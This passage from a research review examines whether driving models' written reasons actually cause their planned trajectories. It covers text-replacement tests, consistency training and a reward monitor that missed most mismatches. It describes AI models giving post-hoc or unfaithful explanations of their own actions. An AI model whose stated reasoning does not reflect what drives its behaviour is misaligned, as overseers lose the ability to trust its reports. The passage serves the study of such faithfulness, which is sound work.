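A stated reason can match the trajectory without influencing it. Suppose the text and the trajectory both depend on a hidden choice in the network between slowing and continuing, and each matches that choice in 95 per cent of scenes, with independent errors. The text and the trajectory agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or 90.5 per cent, of scenes. But the text has no influence on the trajectory, so replacing "slow down" with "continue" in the text would leave the trajectory unchanged.

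*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about small language models trained on synthetic problems. Even a fully consistent chain of steps can be a post-hoc explanation, and the only way to tell whether one step depends on the step before it is to change the earlier step.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models' stated intentions with their actions in simulation, then replaced the text. When a car came within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, ORION's actions agreed with its text 92 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. On this evidence, ORION seems much more faithful.

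The replacements, however, suggested that ORION's path responded to the text but not to its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text that ORION had written while braking throughout a drive on an empty road. The inserted text shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling its words into nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres).

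Alpamayo-1.5 changed its planned distance in the direction the text implied. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Agreement between its text and trajectory was low partly because the text still called for slowing after the car had slowed to a crawl. Nguyen and colleagues warn that Alpamayo-1.5 probably relies on text more than usual in simulation because the images differ from the real ones it learned from.

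ORION also shows why a mismatch doesn't prove the text had no influence. Of the texts the researchers wrote for it by hand, only the one telling it to accelerate made it brake more than usual.

Even when the text caused the trajectory to match it, the match may confirm only the stated action and not the reason for it. "Slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the bend" predict the same fall in speed, so a speed test can't distinguish them. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), which produces reasons for training from recorded drives, has the same ambiguity and selects the reason that best fits the scene.

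### Training for consistency

If a planner writes "slow down" but continues at 8 metres per second, training that rewards agreement can correct the mismatch by teaching it either to write "continue" or to brake. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a study of language models, treats fitting explanations to behaviour and fitting behaviour to explanations as separate procedures. When a driving planner learns its explanation and trajectory together, the reward doesn't determine which one changes.

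Training the planner to write "continue" makes its description more accurate, but the path may be just as independent of the text as before, and the stated reason for continuing may still be wrong. Training it to brake doesn't ensure that the path depends on the text either, since the network could improve a hidden decision that controls both outputs. The reward would be the same whether this happened or the path started to follow the text.

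Training a model to make its text and actions agree may help. Alpamayo-1.5 received additional training for this purpose, and Nguyen and colleagues found that its path responded three to five times as strongly to replaced text as Alpamayo-R1's. They credit the additional training, but Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and learned from more data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Agreement also didn't improve consistently. Compared with Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 had higher agreement near a stop sign (95 per cent against 59 per cent) but lower agreement at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking the road (13 per cent against 64 per cent).

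The reward itself may also be inaccurate. Yu and colleagues based their label-matching monitor on the published description of Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward, and the monitor missed 17 of the 26 mismatches. Their reconstruction may differ from the original, but if the original makes similar errors, it rewards many of the outputs it should penalise.

Foutter and colleagues also tried to reward dependence directly. One of their comparison planners earned more when its chosen path $a$ was more probable after its own reasoning $z$ than after reasoning $\tilde z_k$ for a different manoeuvre, given the same observation $o$:

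$$r_{\text{swap}}=\tanh\Big(10\Big[p(a\mid o,z)-\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}p(a\mid o,\tilde z_k)\Big]\Big).$$

This planner passed all five checks in 43.9 per cent of cases, compared with 43.4 per cent for the planner rewarded for accuracy. Either the reward did little to make the action depend on the text, or it created a dependence that the consistency checks can't detect. Foutter and colleagues don't report which, and they acknowledge that passing the checks is necessary but not sufficient for the text to determine the action.

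Researchers could test what consistency training achieves by training two copies of one planner, one for accuracy alone and the other for accuracy and consistency. In each copy's text, they would replace "slow down" with "continue" and measure the change in planned speed, using a paraphrase as the control. If the consistency-trained copy matches its text more often but its planned speed changes no more than the other copy's, the training has improved the match without making the path depend more on the text. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, similarly counts reasoning as faithful only if the output is consistent and responds to altered reasoning.

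The researchers would also need to test the stated reason itself, because the text can be accurate without affecting the car's path. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes building a new input from the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning. If a planner's explanation cites a pedestrian, the researchers would remove the pedestrian, as in the scene-editing tests. If the consistency-trained copy's explanations more often include road users whose removal changes its path, they have become more faithful, even if editing the text still has no effect.

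Making the path depend more on the text is also risky, since a third of the reasons that Yu and colleagues examined were unreliable. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5 still writes wrong reasons after its consistency training. The paper's method runs the trajectory component with and without the text, then strengthens or weakens the difference between the two results. Weakening the influence of a doubtful reason might make the car drive more safely, but the displayed reason would then explain less of what the car did.
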